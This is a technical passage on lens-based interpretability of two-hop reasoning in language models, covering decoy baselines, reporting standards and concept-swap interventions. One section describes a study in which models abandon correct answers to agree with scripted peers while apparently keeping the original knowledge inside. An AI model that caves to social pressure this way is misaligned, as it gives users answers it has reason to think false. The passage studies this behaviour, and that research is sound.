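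The score leaves out the bias term that some models add after the unembedding, because this term often tracks how common a token is.

Yang and colleagues altered each prompt in TwoHopFact in two ways. Entity substitution replaces the subject with a random one from the same type of question, such as "Thriller" for "Superstition". Relation substitution replaces the relation with one from a handwritten list, producing phrases such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Neither altered phrase should refer to Stevie Wonder. At each layer, the researchers counted how often the bridge concept ("Stevie" in this example) scored higher on the original prompt than on the altered one. The table gives the share at each model's best layer and the results of their second-hop test.

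| Test | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, relation substitution | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

The often-quoted 70% for the first hop is therefore the share of comparisons in which the score rose. A score unrelated to the bridge would rise in half of them. The figure does not show how often the bridge ranked first, or even in the top 1,000.

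Suppose that LLaMA-2 identifies the singer in a share q of cases, and that the score always rises in those cases and rises half the time in the others. The score would then rise in a share q + (1 − q)/2 of all cases, so 71% corresponds to q = 42% and 78% to q = 56%. The real values of q could be higher, since the model may store the singer in a format that the logit lens can't read, or lower, since the score can rise without the model having worked out who the singer is.

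Entity substitution is especially vulnerable to that problem. "Superstition" and "Stevie Wonder" often appear together in text, so the song's title alone could raise the score for "Stevie", whatever the prompt asks about the song. Relation substitution controls for this by keeping the title in both prompts. In the two smaller models, the share was about eight percentage points lower with relation substitution, which suggests association accounts for part of the entity result. In the 70B model, the difference was only two points.

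The 50% baseline is less reliable for relation substitution. With entity substitution, both subjects come from the same set, so if the readout had nothing to do with the song, either prompt would be equally likely to give the higher score. With relation substitution, the original phrase is always ordinary and the substitute is often odd. If a name is less likely to follow "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", then "Stevie" will score lower there for reasons unrelated to who sang it. Other substitutes make the test too hard because they still point to the original answer, as "the country which does not have Zagreb as its capital" strongly suggests Croatia. Checking how often an unrelated singer's name rises under the same substitution would give the real baseline.

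In the 7B model, the share for entity substitution grew with depth and peaked at 71% at layer 31, the last layer. There the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token probabilities, so the 71% partly reflects whether the model would name the singer next rather than what an intermediate layer contains. The 63% for relation substitution comes from layer 20, so it is better evidence about intermediate layers.

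Yang and colleagues also checked whether the first token is a reasonable proxy for the entity. They added a comma after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", adjusted the vector to raise the recall score, and measured whether "Stevie" became more likely to come next. In most of the middle and late layers of the 7B model, its probability rose more often than expected by chance. The direction they measure can therefore influence whether the model names the singer, but the check does not show that the model recalls the singer without the adjustment.

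### The weaker evidence for the second hop

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the model's output with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score is

−½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

where p₂ and p₁ are the output distributions for the two-hop and one-hop prompts, and H is the cross-entropy, which is lower when one distribution predicts the other well. Using the model's own one-hop output, and not the true answer, means that the test still works if the model is wrong about who the mother is.

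They then moved the vector h_ℓ in the direction that raises the recall score fastest and calculated whether consistency would begin to rise or fall. It rose in 61% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. These figures count only the direction of the change, so they don't show how much the output moved.

In a randomly initialised model, consistency rose about half the time, which confirms the 50% baseline for a model that has learned nothing. A trained model could still exceed 50% without using knowledge of Stevie Wonder's mother. The one-hop prompt contains his name, so pushing the vector towards "Stevie" might make the two outputs more alike for that reason alone. Repeating the test with another singer's name would show how much of the effect is specific to the right name.

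In the 7B model, both hops succeeded in up to 46% of cases with entity substitution and 38% with relation substitution, against 25% by chance. The paper's claim that up to 23% of question types exceed 80% overstates the result, because the threshold used was 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In the 70B model, twelve of the 52 types (23%) passed the 64% threshold with entity substitution, and nine did with relation substitution.

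Larger models did better on the first hop, with most of the gain between 13B and 70B. With entity substitution, the number of question types where the first-hop share exceeded 80% rose from 18 to 25 to 34 from the smallest model to the largest. For the second hop, it fell from 10 to 7 to 5. Yang and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that, as models grow, their knowledge of single facts improves faster than their ability to combine them. The evidence comes from three models in one family, so it doesn't show that scale never helps with the second hop. The logit-lens direction may also represent the concept less accurately in the larger model.

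Yang and colleagues suggest that their figures may be a lower bound, because they follow only one route through the model and change one layer at a time. Missing other routes can make the figures too low, but false matches inflate them, so the figures aren't strictly a lower bound.

### How often a concept appears by chance

Top-k measures have a chance level too, and it depends on how many readouts the researcher searches. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the researcher reads 30 layers at 12 positions, and each of these 360 cells lists 10 tokens at random, independently of the others. The probability that a given token appears somewhere is

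1 − (1 − 10/100,000)^360 ≈ 3.5%

If the bridge turned up in 40% of questions, chance would seem an unlikely explanation.

Real readouts don't draw tokens at random from the vocabulary, however. For a question about the national anthem of some country, a lens might list mostly countries, even if the model hasn't worked out which one. Suppose that each of only 20 cells lists 10 of 200 country names at random. A given country then appears somewhere with probability

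1 − (1 − 10/200)^20 ≈ 64%

A recovery rate of 70% would now be barely above chance, although the researcher searched far fewer cells.

Neither calculation gives the chance level of a real experiment. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so their lists overlap. If all 20 cells listed the same ten countries, the probability would be only 5%. Some names, such as the United States, will also appear far more often than others. Nobody can calculate these effects in advance, so the baseline has to be measured with concepts from the same category as the bridge. Random vocabulary words would give a figure close to the first calculation and make almost any lens look good.

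### Subtracting a decoy from the same category

A decoy is a concept of the same kind as the bridge that the question gives no reason to represent. The researcher looks for both in the same readouts and subtracts:

score = hit@k(bridge) − hit@k(decoy)

Here hit@k is 1 if the concept is among the top k tokens and 0 otherwise. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used this score to study language models that give in to a majority. They took two-hop facts that a model knew, mostly from TwoHopFact, and let the model answer correctly. Three scripted "peers" then insisted on the same wrong answer. When the model gave in and repeated it, Ni and Zou checked whether its original bridge was still readable at the token just before the new answer.

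Each decoy was the bridge of another fact in the same category that had a different answer, and it appeared nowhere in the conversation. Ni and Zou used k = 100, at most 0.08% of the models' vocabularies. The decoys reached the top 100 in 2% to 5% of cases, at least 25 times as often as random tokens would. Only a small part of the difference arises because names with several words have several chances to match.

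They averaged the score over a range of layers, which they had chosen using separate questions and registered before the test. The table gives their Jacobian lens results for models that had given in. It also shows how many times higher the bridge ranked than the decoy, converted from the published averages in orders of magnitude.

| Model | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 | Rank advantage over decoy |
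|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 25 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 3 times |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 7 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 3.5 times |

Three of the four models appear to have dropped the bridge at k = 10, but all four appear to have kept it at k = 500. Ni and Zou originally planned to use k = 10, but no layers met the selection rule at that threshold on the development questions, so they switched to k = 100 before running any test. That is a legitimate use of development data, but the results therefore show a weak trace of the bridge in most models, which a person scanning the top ten words would usually have missed.

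The score for Qwen3.5-4B falls when k rises from 100 to 500, although the rate at which the bridge appears in the top k can't fall as k rises. The decoy rate must have risen more than the bridge rate, reaching about 15% or more at k = 500. This is a reason to report both rates and not only the difference.

The choice of k also affects comparisons between lenses. For Gemma at k = 100, the Jacobian lens scored 0.24 and the logit lens 0.05. At k = 500 the gap shrank to 0.07, and without any threshold the logit lens did slightly better. Both lenses ranked the bridge above the decoy, but the logit lens mostly placed the bridge outside the top 100.

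### False matches and how to control for them

Some false matches come from **shared tokens**, as with Stevie Wonder and Stevie Nicks. The problem is worse for titles and institutions. In TwoHopFact, the bridge between Shere Khan and Rudyard Kipling is *The Jungle Book*, which begins with "The", so a score based on the first token measures almost nothing specific to the book. Ni and Zou searched for the first token of every longer word in a name, excluding generic words such as "University", and used the best rank among those tokens. They also deleted any token that two of the compared names had in common. As a result, 23% of the bridges in one category dropped out because they shared all their distinctive words with the answer.

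Frequent tokens can rank high in almost any readout, as Belrose and colleagues' measurements of the logit lens's bias suggest. Subtracting the hit rate of a decoy doesn't fully correct for this. Suppose the United States is the bridge in half of the questions, and a useless lens lists only that country in every readout. The bridge's hit rate is then 50%. When the bridge is the United States, the decoy is another country and never matches. In the other questions, about half of the decoys are the United States, so the overall decoy rate is 25%. The lens scores 0.25, the difference between the two rates, even though its readouts contain no information about the question.

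Checking the same word on other questions exposes the error, because the lens lists the United States just as often when it isn't the bridge. A researcher can combine this check with a decoy by taking a double difference:

[bridge on its own question − bridge on another question] − [decoy on the first question − decoy on the other]

For the useless lens, this is zero whenever neither the decoy nor the other question's bridge depends on the readout, because the lens gives the same list each time.

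Subtracting each token's average over many questions does much the same for the whole vocabulary. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) does this in its pipeline for decoding a model's hidden steps. The result depends on whether probabilities or log probabilities are subtracted. Suppose "the" has a probability of 20% on average and 21% on this question, while "Peru" has 0.1% on average and 0.8% here. Subtracting probabilities still ranks "the" first, because it rises by 1 percentage point and "Peru" by only 0.7. Subtracting log probabilities puts "Peru" far ahead, because it is eight times as likely as usual. Subtracting averages can also remove real signal if many of the questions share a bridge.

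**Words associated with the prompt** are harder to exclude. "Webs" may bring up "spider" whether or not the sentence asks about the animal that spins them. A same-category decoy such as "ant" does not control for this, because "webs" is not as closely associated with ants. The right control is a matched prompt that keeps the suggestive word but no longer refers to the bridge, as in relation substitution.

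In a related check, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. "Orange" became the top word in the Jacobian lens at several layers. Without the instruction, target concepts almost never ranked first at any layer or position, so the copied sentence alone could not explain the hits. But telling the models to ignore a concept also produced some hits, and with some wordings, just mentioning the concept had almost as much effect as telling them to focus on it. A word in the prompt can therefore produce a strong match for a concept that the task doesn't require.

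The bridge can become readable because the model associates it with the answer. If a model has reached "Lula" by a shortcut, that may make her son's name readable. The early answers in *Layer-Order Inversion* suggest that the answer may well be present soon enough to cause this. The bridge can also get a score without being present, because the lens's directions can overlap. If the directions for "spider" and "eight" have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a vector with 10 units of "eight" and nothing else scores 2 on "spider".

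Ni and Zou's experiment contains a likely example. The peers' wrong answer came from another fact with its own bridge, which nobody mentioned. In models that switched to the peers' answer, this bridge also scored well above the decoy, at 0.40 for Qwen3.5-4B. When a peer only mentioned the wrong answer and the model kept its own, the score was 0.02. In most of these questions the answer doesn't determine the bridge, so the high score doesn't show that the model worked out a reason for its new answer. If the peers say that someone's birthplace is in Spain, the model can't tell from this which Spanish city their fact involved. "Spain" probably makes many Spanish cities more readable, and the decoy was always a city in a different country. Ni and Zou therefore don't claim that the models inferred the peers' premise.

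The same weakness affects their main result for the original bridge, because those decoys also had a different answer. A decoy with the same answer, such as another Spanish city, would separate the bridge from other concepts associated with the answer. Some questions have no such decoy. For example, only one country has Madrid as its capital, so landmark questions that go from a country to its capital require an intervention instead.

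When the bridge concept is a number, its decoys should be close to it in value. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model silently count the 40 characters in a line, the readout contained "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". Brauer and colleagues also report that many wrong readings were off by one or were other quantities from the same calculation. For a sum of 21, 20 and 22 are much better decoys than 68.

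### Untrained models and shuffled labels

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses showed brain regions apparently responding to social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, because several common methods produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

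One such test is to run a lens on an untrained copy of the model. The copy has the same layers, tokens and prompts but no knowledge of singers or spiders, so a high recovery rate would point to a mistake in the scoring, such as a bridge that shares a token with the prompt. A low rate proves little, though, because the untrained model hasn't learned to list countries when the question asks for one or to associate webs with spiders. Its chance level is close to the 3.5% from the first calculation, while the trained model's may be closer to 64%.

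Shuffling the labels is usually more informative. The researcher keeps the trained model's readouts but scores each against the bridge of another question from the same category. Repeating this a thousand times gives the distribution of recovery rates to expect if the readouts reflected only the category. If the real rate exceeds 990 of the thousand shuffled rates, the category alone is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling doesn't control for the bridge's associations with the subject or the answer, because it breaks those links too.

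### When the score is near zero

A low score also needs a control. In an earlier experiment, Ni and Zou had models answer multiple-choice questions and looked for the original letter after a model had given in to its peers. The letter ranked first in only about 6% of cases, which could suggest that the majority had changed the models' preferred answers and not only their reported ones. Ni and Zou then ran a positive control, where they knew what the lens should find. A coordinator told the model which letter to report regardless of its own view, so that the reported and preferred letters differed. The lens ranked the preferred letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Since it failed to detect a disagreement that was certainly there, the 6% result can't show whether the majority had changed the models' preferred answers.

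The two-hop version has a similar limit. When a coordinator dictated the wrong answer, the original bridge scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 across those three when they answered alone. A model that only has to repeat an answer may not compute its own. Llama-3.1-8B also scored only 0.03 after adopting its peers' answer, but 0.25 when Ni and Zou hid its earlier answer from the conversation. Near-zero scores can therefore depend on the prompt, and they don't show that the model lacks or has rejected the knowledge.

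### A minimal reporting standard

The number of questions can make a result look more certain than it is, because questions with the same bridge are not independent. Ni and Zou's 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B rests on 54 cases but only 18 bridges. Treating the cases as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.92, while resampling whole bridges gives 0.67 to 0.92. A report of a recovery rate should give at least the following:

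1. The number of questions and of distinct bridges, and how many questions each filter removed.
2. The exact tokens that count as a match, including how the study treats long names, translations and shared words.
3. The layers and positions searched, which questions the researchers used to choose them, and whether one hit is enough or the score is an average.
4. Results at several values of k, plus a measure without a threshold, such as the median rank.
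5. The hit rate of same-category decoys over the same layers and positions, next to the bridge's own rate.
6. The bridge's hit rate on matched prompts that keep the subject but no longer refer to the bridge.
7. A confidence interval that resamples bridges.
8. A positive control in which the model must represent the concept, such as a one-hop question read just before the model names it.

With invented numbers, such a result could read: "The bridge was in the top 10 at one or more of layers 18 to 26 for 46% of 240 held-out questions (95% interval 37% to 55%), which covered 95 bridges. The rate was 17% for decoys and 22% for the same bridges on matched prompts." Readers need the decoy and matched-prompt rates to judge whether 46% is more than chance would produce.

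## Testing whether the model uses the recovered concept

A bridge concept can outrank every decoy in the readouts and still have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, researchers change the vector partway through a run, compute the remaining layers as usual, and compare the new output with the original.

### Removing, replacing and swapping a concept

Ablation removes a concept's direction from the vector. If v is the lens direction for "spider", the new vector is

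h − (⟨v, h⟩ / ⟨v, v⟩) v

With h = (3, 1, 5) and v pointing along the first axis, this gives (0, 1, 5). If the model no longer answers "8", the answer may have depended on "spider", but any large enough change to the vector would also make the answer wrong. Researchers therefore also remove a random direction, or the direction for another animal, and check that this harms the answer less. Ablation tests whether the answer gets worse, but it doesn't predict what the model will answer instead.

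Activation patching does make such a prediction. The researcher runs the model on a second question, such as "The number of legs on the animal that lives in an anthill is", saves the vector at one layer and position, and copies it into the same place in the run on the spider question. If the answer changes to 6, something in the copied vector determines the number of legs. The trouble is that the copy includes everything the model had computed at that point, and in a late layer this may include "6" itself. (Back-patching is the same operation with a vector from a later layer of the same question, and researchers have also transplanted vectors between questions at filler tokens.)

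A coordinate swap changes much less. It exchanges the amounts of two concepts in the vector and leaves everything else alone. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens directions v₁ for "spider" and v₂ for "ant". The lens coordinates c = (c₁, c₂) are the two amounts for which c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ comes closest to h. They equal V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. If s is the function that exchanges the two coordinates, the new vector is

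h + V(s(c) − c)

Suppose the two directions have length 1 and lie along the first two axes. For h = (3, 1, 5), the coordinates are c = (3, 1), so s(c) = (1, 3) and s(c) − c = (−2, 2). Adding this difference to the first two entries of h gives (1, 3, 5). The third entry, which might encode that the question asks for a number, stays at 5.

Real lens directions overlap, which is why the formula needs a pseudoinverse. For example, if v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with the same h, the inner products with h are 3 and 2.6. But part of the 2.6 comes only from the overlap between the "ant" and "spider" directions. The actual coordinates are 2.25 and 1.25, and swapping them changes h to (2.6, 1.8, 5).

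Multiplying out the formula shows how strong a swap is:

h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

The swap changes the vector substantially only if the vector contains much more of the first concept than of the second and the two directions differ. When neither concept is present, both coordinates are near zero and the swap has almost no effect. Some experiments double the change to compensate for a weak concept.

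Gurnee and colleagues usually swap at every token position and over a range of layers, because later layers or other positions could otherwise supply "spider" again. A swap over several layers has to clamp the coordinates at their exchanged values, since exchanging them a second time would restore the original. Each layer needs only one pair of directions for all positions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that fitting the lens averages over positions, so position matters only when a researcher reads or intervenes. Because the swap covers every position, a successful one shows that the concept affects the answer but not at which token.

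### Swapping the bridge in two-hop questions

The swap from "spider" to "ant" that changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6" was of this kind, applied at all positions. Neither number was part of the swap, so the natural explanation is that later layers look up the number of legs for whichever animal the vector represents.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts with one-token bridges. For each prompt, they drew the substitute at random from the same category as the bridge. They counted a success only if the substitute's answer became the model's top output.

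| Model | Successful swaps | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 27 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 35 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 35 of 50 |

With so few prompts, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 56% to 81% for the 70% figure and from 40% to 67% for the 54% figure. Haiku, the smallest of the three, may be harder to redirect, but a difference of eight prompts is weak evidence for that.

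The success criterion is strict, because a swap that only damaged the vector would rarely produce the one answer that fits the substitute. It is less strict for questions with few plausible answers. If a disrupted model tends to answer "6" when asked how many legs any animal has, some successes are accidental. Swapping in an animal that doesn't have six legs and counting how often the model still answers "6" would measure this.

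A successful swap shows that later layers can use the bridge's direction to reach an answer. It is weaker evidence that the model needed the bridge in the unmodified run, where a shortcut may also have favoured "8". Ablation tests this more directly. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions over a range of layers, but kept those for any word among the model's ten most likely outputs. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on the 50 two-hop prompts fell from near the maximum to near zero. Most of the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed.

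So two-hop answers depend unusually heavily on whatever the lens can read. But this experiment removes ten directions at once. These could correspond to words for the relation or the answer type as well as the bridge, so the experiment doesn't show that the model needs the bridge in particular.

### What a failed swap may mean

The swap failed on 15 of the 50 prompts in Sonnet 4.5. The model may have taken a shortcut on those prompts and never used the bridge. There are several other explanations, and the overall rate can't distinguish them.

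The bridge may have been only weakly present along its lens direction, in which case the formula makes a small change. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in a related test that swapped concepts the prompt does name, such as France in "the capital of France is". Swaps failed mostly where the original concept's direction had a low cosine similarity with the vector before the intervention, and success also varied sharply between categories of concept. Of 192 trials, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. In most failures the original answer stayed on top, but the substitute's answer had often moved up the ranking, so many of these swaps had the intended effect but were too weak to change the top answer.

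The lens direction may also be a poor match for the direction the model uses, because averaging Jacobians over a corpus gives only an approximation. The error matters more for an intervention than for a readout. A slightly wrong direction can still rank "spider" first, but subtracting it leaves part of the model's "spider" representation in place and removes some unrelated content.

Names with several tokens are an extreme case. When a prompt described Tchaikovsky only as the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model correctly gave his nationality as "Russian". Gurnee and colleagues tried to change this answer by swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven inside the model. The swap failed with the Jacobian lens's directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two composers' names. It worked with the template lens, which has a direction for each whole name, and the answer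 became "German". The model was therefore using the composer, and the first swap failed only because it had the wrong directions. Multi-token names can't explain the 15 failures, since all 50 bridges have one-token names, but a model may represent even a one-token concept along a different direction from the lens's.

A researcher should also check that the model can correctly state the second fact for the substitute. If it can't state how many legs a lobster has, swapping in "lobster" can't produce the right number, however well the intervention works.

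### Does the bridge's direction already contain the answer?

The main alternative explanation for the successful swaps is that the direction for "spider" also partly encodes "eight" and the direction for "ant" partly encodes "six". The swap would then change the answer directly, without any later layer retrieving the number of legs.

A small example shows how this could happen. Let the four entries of a vector stand for spider, ant, eight and six, and suppose the lens directions are

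v_spider = (1, 0, 0.2, 0) and v_ant = (0, 1, 0, 0.2)

If h = (5, 0, 1, 0), which is 5 times v_spider, the swap produces (0, 5, 0, 1). The "eight" entry drops from 1 to 0 and the "six" entry rises from 0 to 1. This change alone could alter the output if the final scores of the two answers were already close.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a more specific version in his review of the paper. His review is one of the commentaries Anthropic invited, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Perhaps the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for being a capital city. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could then work out in parallel that the subject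 is French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two directions. Swapping France for another country would change the answer even though the model never went from a country to its capital in a separate step.

Gurnee and colleagues reply that if the bridge swap worked by changing the answer's own direction, it should take effect at the same depth as a swap of the two answers. But in Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. In some layers, then, changing "spider" to "ant" redirects the model's answer while changing "8" to "6" has much less effect, as expected if the model has identified the animal but not yet the number. Nanda finds this convincing evidence against both versions of the objection.

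The timing comparison is good evidence that smuggled answers don't explain the results as a whole. But it covers only trials where the swap succeeded, and the two swaps may work at the same depth for some prompts even if their medians differ. Smuggled answers could still explain the results for those prompts.

Such prompts do seem to exist in other models. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 passages of text. On some prompts Nanda looked at, patching the answer worked about as well as patching the bridge. Over the full set of two-hop questions, swapping the bridge at first seemed to have a weak effect, but on closer examination swapping the answer "turned out to strictly dominate". Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could combine were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are related in the way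 he describes.

That explanation may be right, but it is a guess, and the replication doesn't confirm the two-hop result on a model that outsiders can inspect. The same group reproduced the effect of swaps on multilingual prompts but could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, possibly because of mistakes in their own experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model than Claude.

The objection is much less plausible when the same substitute leads to different answers. In the arithmetic problem described earlier, substituting 63 favoured one answer when it replaced 21 and another when it replaced 42. A direction for 63 that contained both answers couldn't select the right one each time. Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues has the same advantage. They showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad,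 and asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. "Repeat" words appeared in the lens after a happy outcome and "switch" words after a sad one. Exchanging them reversed the model's choice in both cases. "Switch" means B only because the previous choice was A, so there is no reason to expect its lens direction to contain "B".

Factual questions rarely offer such a clean separation. Swapping France for China appropriately changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so the direction for "China" would have to carry "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" at once. In Nanda's version of the objection, it could carry all three, and the rest of the question would select among them.

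A more direct control would remove the answers from the swap. In the four-entry example, the swap adds (−5, 5, −1, 1) to the vector. Projecting out the directions for "eight" and "six" leaves (−5, 5, 0, 0). If the answer still changes to 6, some later layer must have derived the number from "ant".

### Splitting an independent probe

All these swaps use directions from the lens, so they can't show whether the model relies mainly on the part of a concept that the lens can read. The model might have several representations of "China" and rely more on one that the lens can't read. For comparison, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each bridge concept without using the lens.

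They collected prompts that imply the same bridge through different clues and ask different questions about it. To make a probe for the bridge, they averaged the model's vectors over these prompts and subtracted the average over all bridges. Because the questions differ, the prompts don't all share an answer, so the probe should contain less of any particular answer.

They then split each probe into two parts. The first is the positively weighted combination of 25 lens directions that best approximates the probe, and it accounts for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance. The second is the remainder. On 90 two-hop prompts, they swapped the bridge for an alternative, such as China for France, using different directions each time.

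| What the researchers swapped | Substitute's answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The two words' own lens directions | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest of the probe, with the bridge's lens coordinates clamped | 6% |

The lens part is a small share of the probe but has more than twice the effect of the rest. The last row tests how the rest achieves its 28% success rate. Changing it at one layer could lead later layers to write "France" along the lens directions, which could then change the answer. When the researchers blocked this route by holding the bridge's lens coordinates at their values from the unmodified run, the success rate fell to 6%. They conclude that the rest of the probe works mostly through the lens directions.

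Clamping the coordinates to their original values stops the change to "France" from acting through them, but it also keeps "China" strongly present while the rest of the vector has changed. The 6% could partly reflect "China" overriding "France". Clamping the coordinates to a neutral value, such as their average over unrelated questions, would help separate the two effects.

The 61% doesn't settle the smuggling objection either, because the 25 lens directions that best approximate a probe for China could include one for "Beijing". The swap would then move a capital along with the country. The result does support reading bridges with the Jacobian lens, because the readable part of a concept has most of the influence on two-hop answers, at least in this model and for bridges that the lens can name.

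### Which lens gives the most effective directions

Gurnee and colleagues also compared how the directions of the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses affect the model's output. They removed each lens's direction for the bridge and measured the KL divergence between the original and new outputs. On two-hop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. In all three Claude models, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also produced the substitute's answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

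The ablation comparison favours the Jacobian lens because the lens's directions come from derivatives of the model's output. They would therefore tend to have large effects on the output even if they described the bridge no better. The swap comparison is fairer because success requires a particular answer, not just a large change. The logit lens can still be good enough for this kind of work. Gurnee and colleagues report that Li and colleagues had earlier used it to read the bridge from middle layers, then redirected the answer by patching along the decoded directions.

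*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an outside study of Minerva-7B, takes a less favourable view of the Jacobian lens as a tool for intervention. It found the lens useful for reading. At 16% of the model's depth, the lens already listed competing painters for a question about the Mona Lisa, while the logit lens showed nothing related. But when the researchers removed the direction for a false answer in 25 prompts, the response got worse in three of them, and they concluded that the lens is mainly useful for diagnosis. The test is narrow because 18 of the 25 prompts were framed in the same way.

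The same study found its automatic scoring of interventions unreliable because it counted as corrections some answers that had been right from the start, some that named the right entity but were still false, and some that had become worse. For a two-hop swap, it is safer to write down the expected answer beforehand and accept only that answer.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

A passage's language often appears in the readouts even in tasks that don't depend on that readout. In the experiment with Spanish passages described at the start, "Spanish" appeared in both kinds of task. When the recovered concept was swapped from Spanish to French, the model named the language as French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", and gave the franc as the currency before the euro. Across eight passages, these answers changed to match the swap on nearly every trial.

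The same swap barely affected the other two tasks, continuing the passage and checking it for a change of language. When the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage, the model still noticed it, although the swap should have made the surrounding text look French too. Since "Spanish" was present and the swap clearly affected the other questions, this suggests that the model doesn't rely on the recovered concept for these two tasks. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the swap covered only the question's tokens, and the model could have picked up the language from the passage's own tokens when continuing the text.

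Line length is the opposite case. Language models can break lines at a consistent width, which requires some record of how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages with regular line breaks. For each passage, they asked it to continue the text, give the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number written as a word.

| Task, for one example passage | Numbers in the readouts | Answer | Answer after swapping the forties for the sixties |
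|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line in about the right place | Same line break |
| Give the length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

When the model continued the text, it broke the lines correctly even though the lens showed no number at any position, so it must have stored the line length in some form that the lens didn't detect. The swap left the line break unchanged, but this adds little evidence. With no numbers in the readouts, the coordinates were presumably close to zero, and exchanging two values near zero barely changes the vector.

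The first-letter question resembles a two-hop question because the model has to find the number and then use it for something else, without ever writing it. Numbers were most common in the readouts for this question, and the swap changed the answer as predicted. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that models put information into this readable form when a task requires reporting it or using it flexibly, and leave it out when a well-practised routine is enough. They say they can't yet predict which kind of processing a new task will involve.

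If this is right, the bridge may be missing from the readouts for the questions a model has seen most often. The model could answer a familiar two-hop question with a routine that uses the bridge in an unreadable form, so a missing bridge would not imply a shortcut.

A model can also use a concept differently at different depths. In another experiment, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France without naming it. The researchers asked the model to name either that country or one the sentence was not describing. Removing the lens direction for "France" between 38% and 54% of the model's depth didn't stop the model from naming the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have named a different one. Removing the direction between 75% and 92% made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. A researcher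 who tested the earlier layers with only the naming task would have concluded that the model didn't use the concept there.

### Evidence from other methods

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a bridge concept inside Claude 3.5 Haiku before the Jacobian lens existed. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin", and built an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influence which others on a single prompt. The features come from a transcoder, a substitute for the model's MLPs that keeps only a few features active at a time. Researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it, so a feature can stand for a concept that has no one-token name.

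In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" separately activates features that favour naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to "Austin", bypassing Texas. The model apparently uses both the two-step route and the shortcut in the same run, so it can be a mistake to ask which one it used.

The researchers then replaced the Texas features with features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The result agrees with the coordinate swaps and doesn't rely on lens directions, but it is still open to the smuggling objection because the California features might also promote "Sacramento" directly. The graph describes an approximation of the model, and the researchers report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of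 the prompts they try.

Gurnee and colleagues later built a similar graph from lens directions for the arithmetic problem with 21, 42 and 49. Most of the influence on the answer passed through nodes that collect what the lens directions leave out. So the readable steps are only part of the computation, even on a problem where every intermediate result is readable and the swaps work.

Older work supplies the bridge when the model seems to lack it. *Memory Injections* (2023) compares attention heads in GPT-2 Small on one-hop prompts and their two-hop counterparts. Attention heads are the separate units within an attention layer that move information between positions. The researchers translated each head's output into words and found that the outputs differed between the two prompts. They attributed the differences to the model's failure to bring in the entity that the two-hop prompt only describes.

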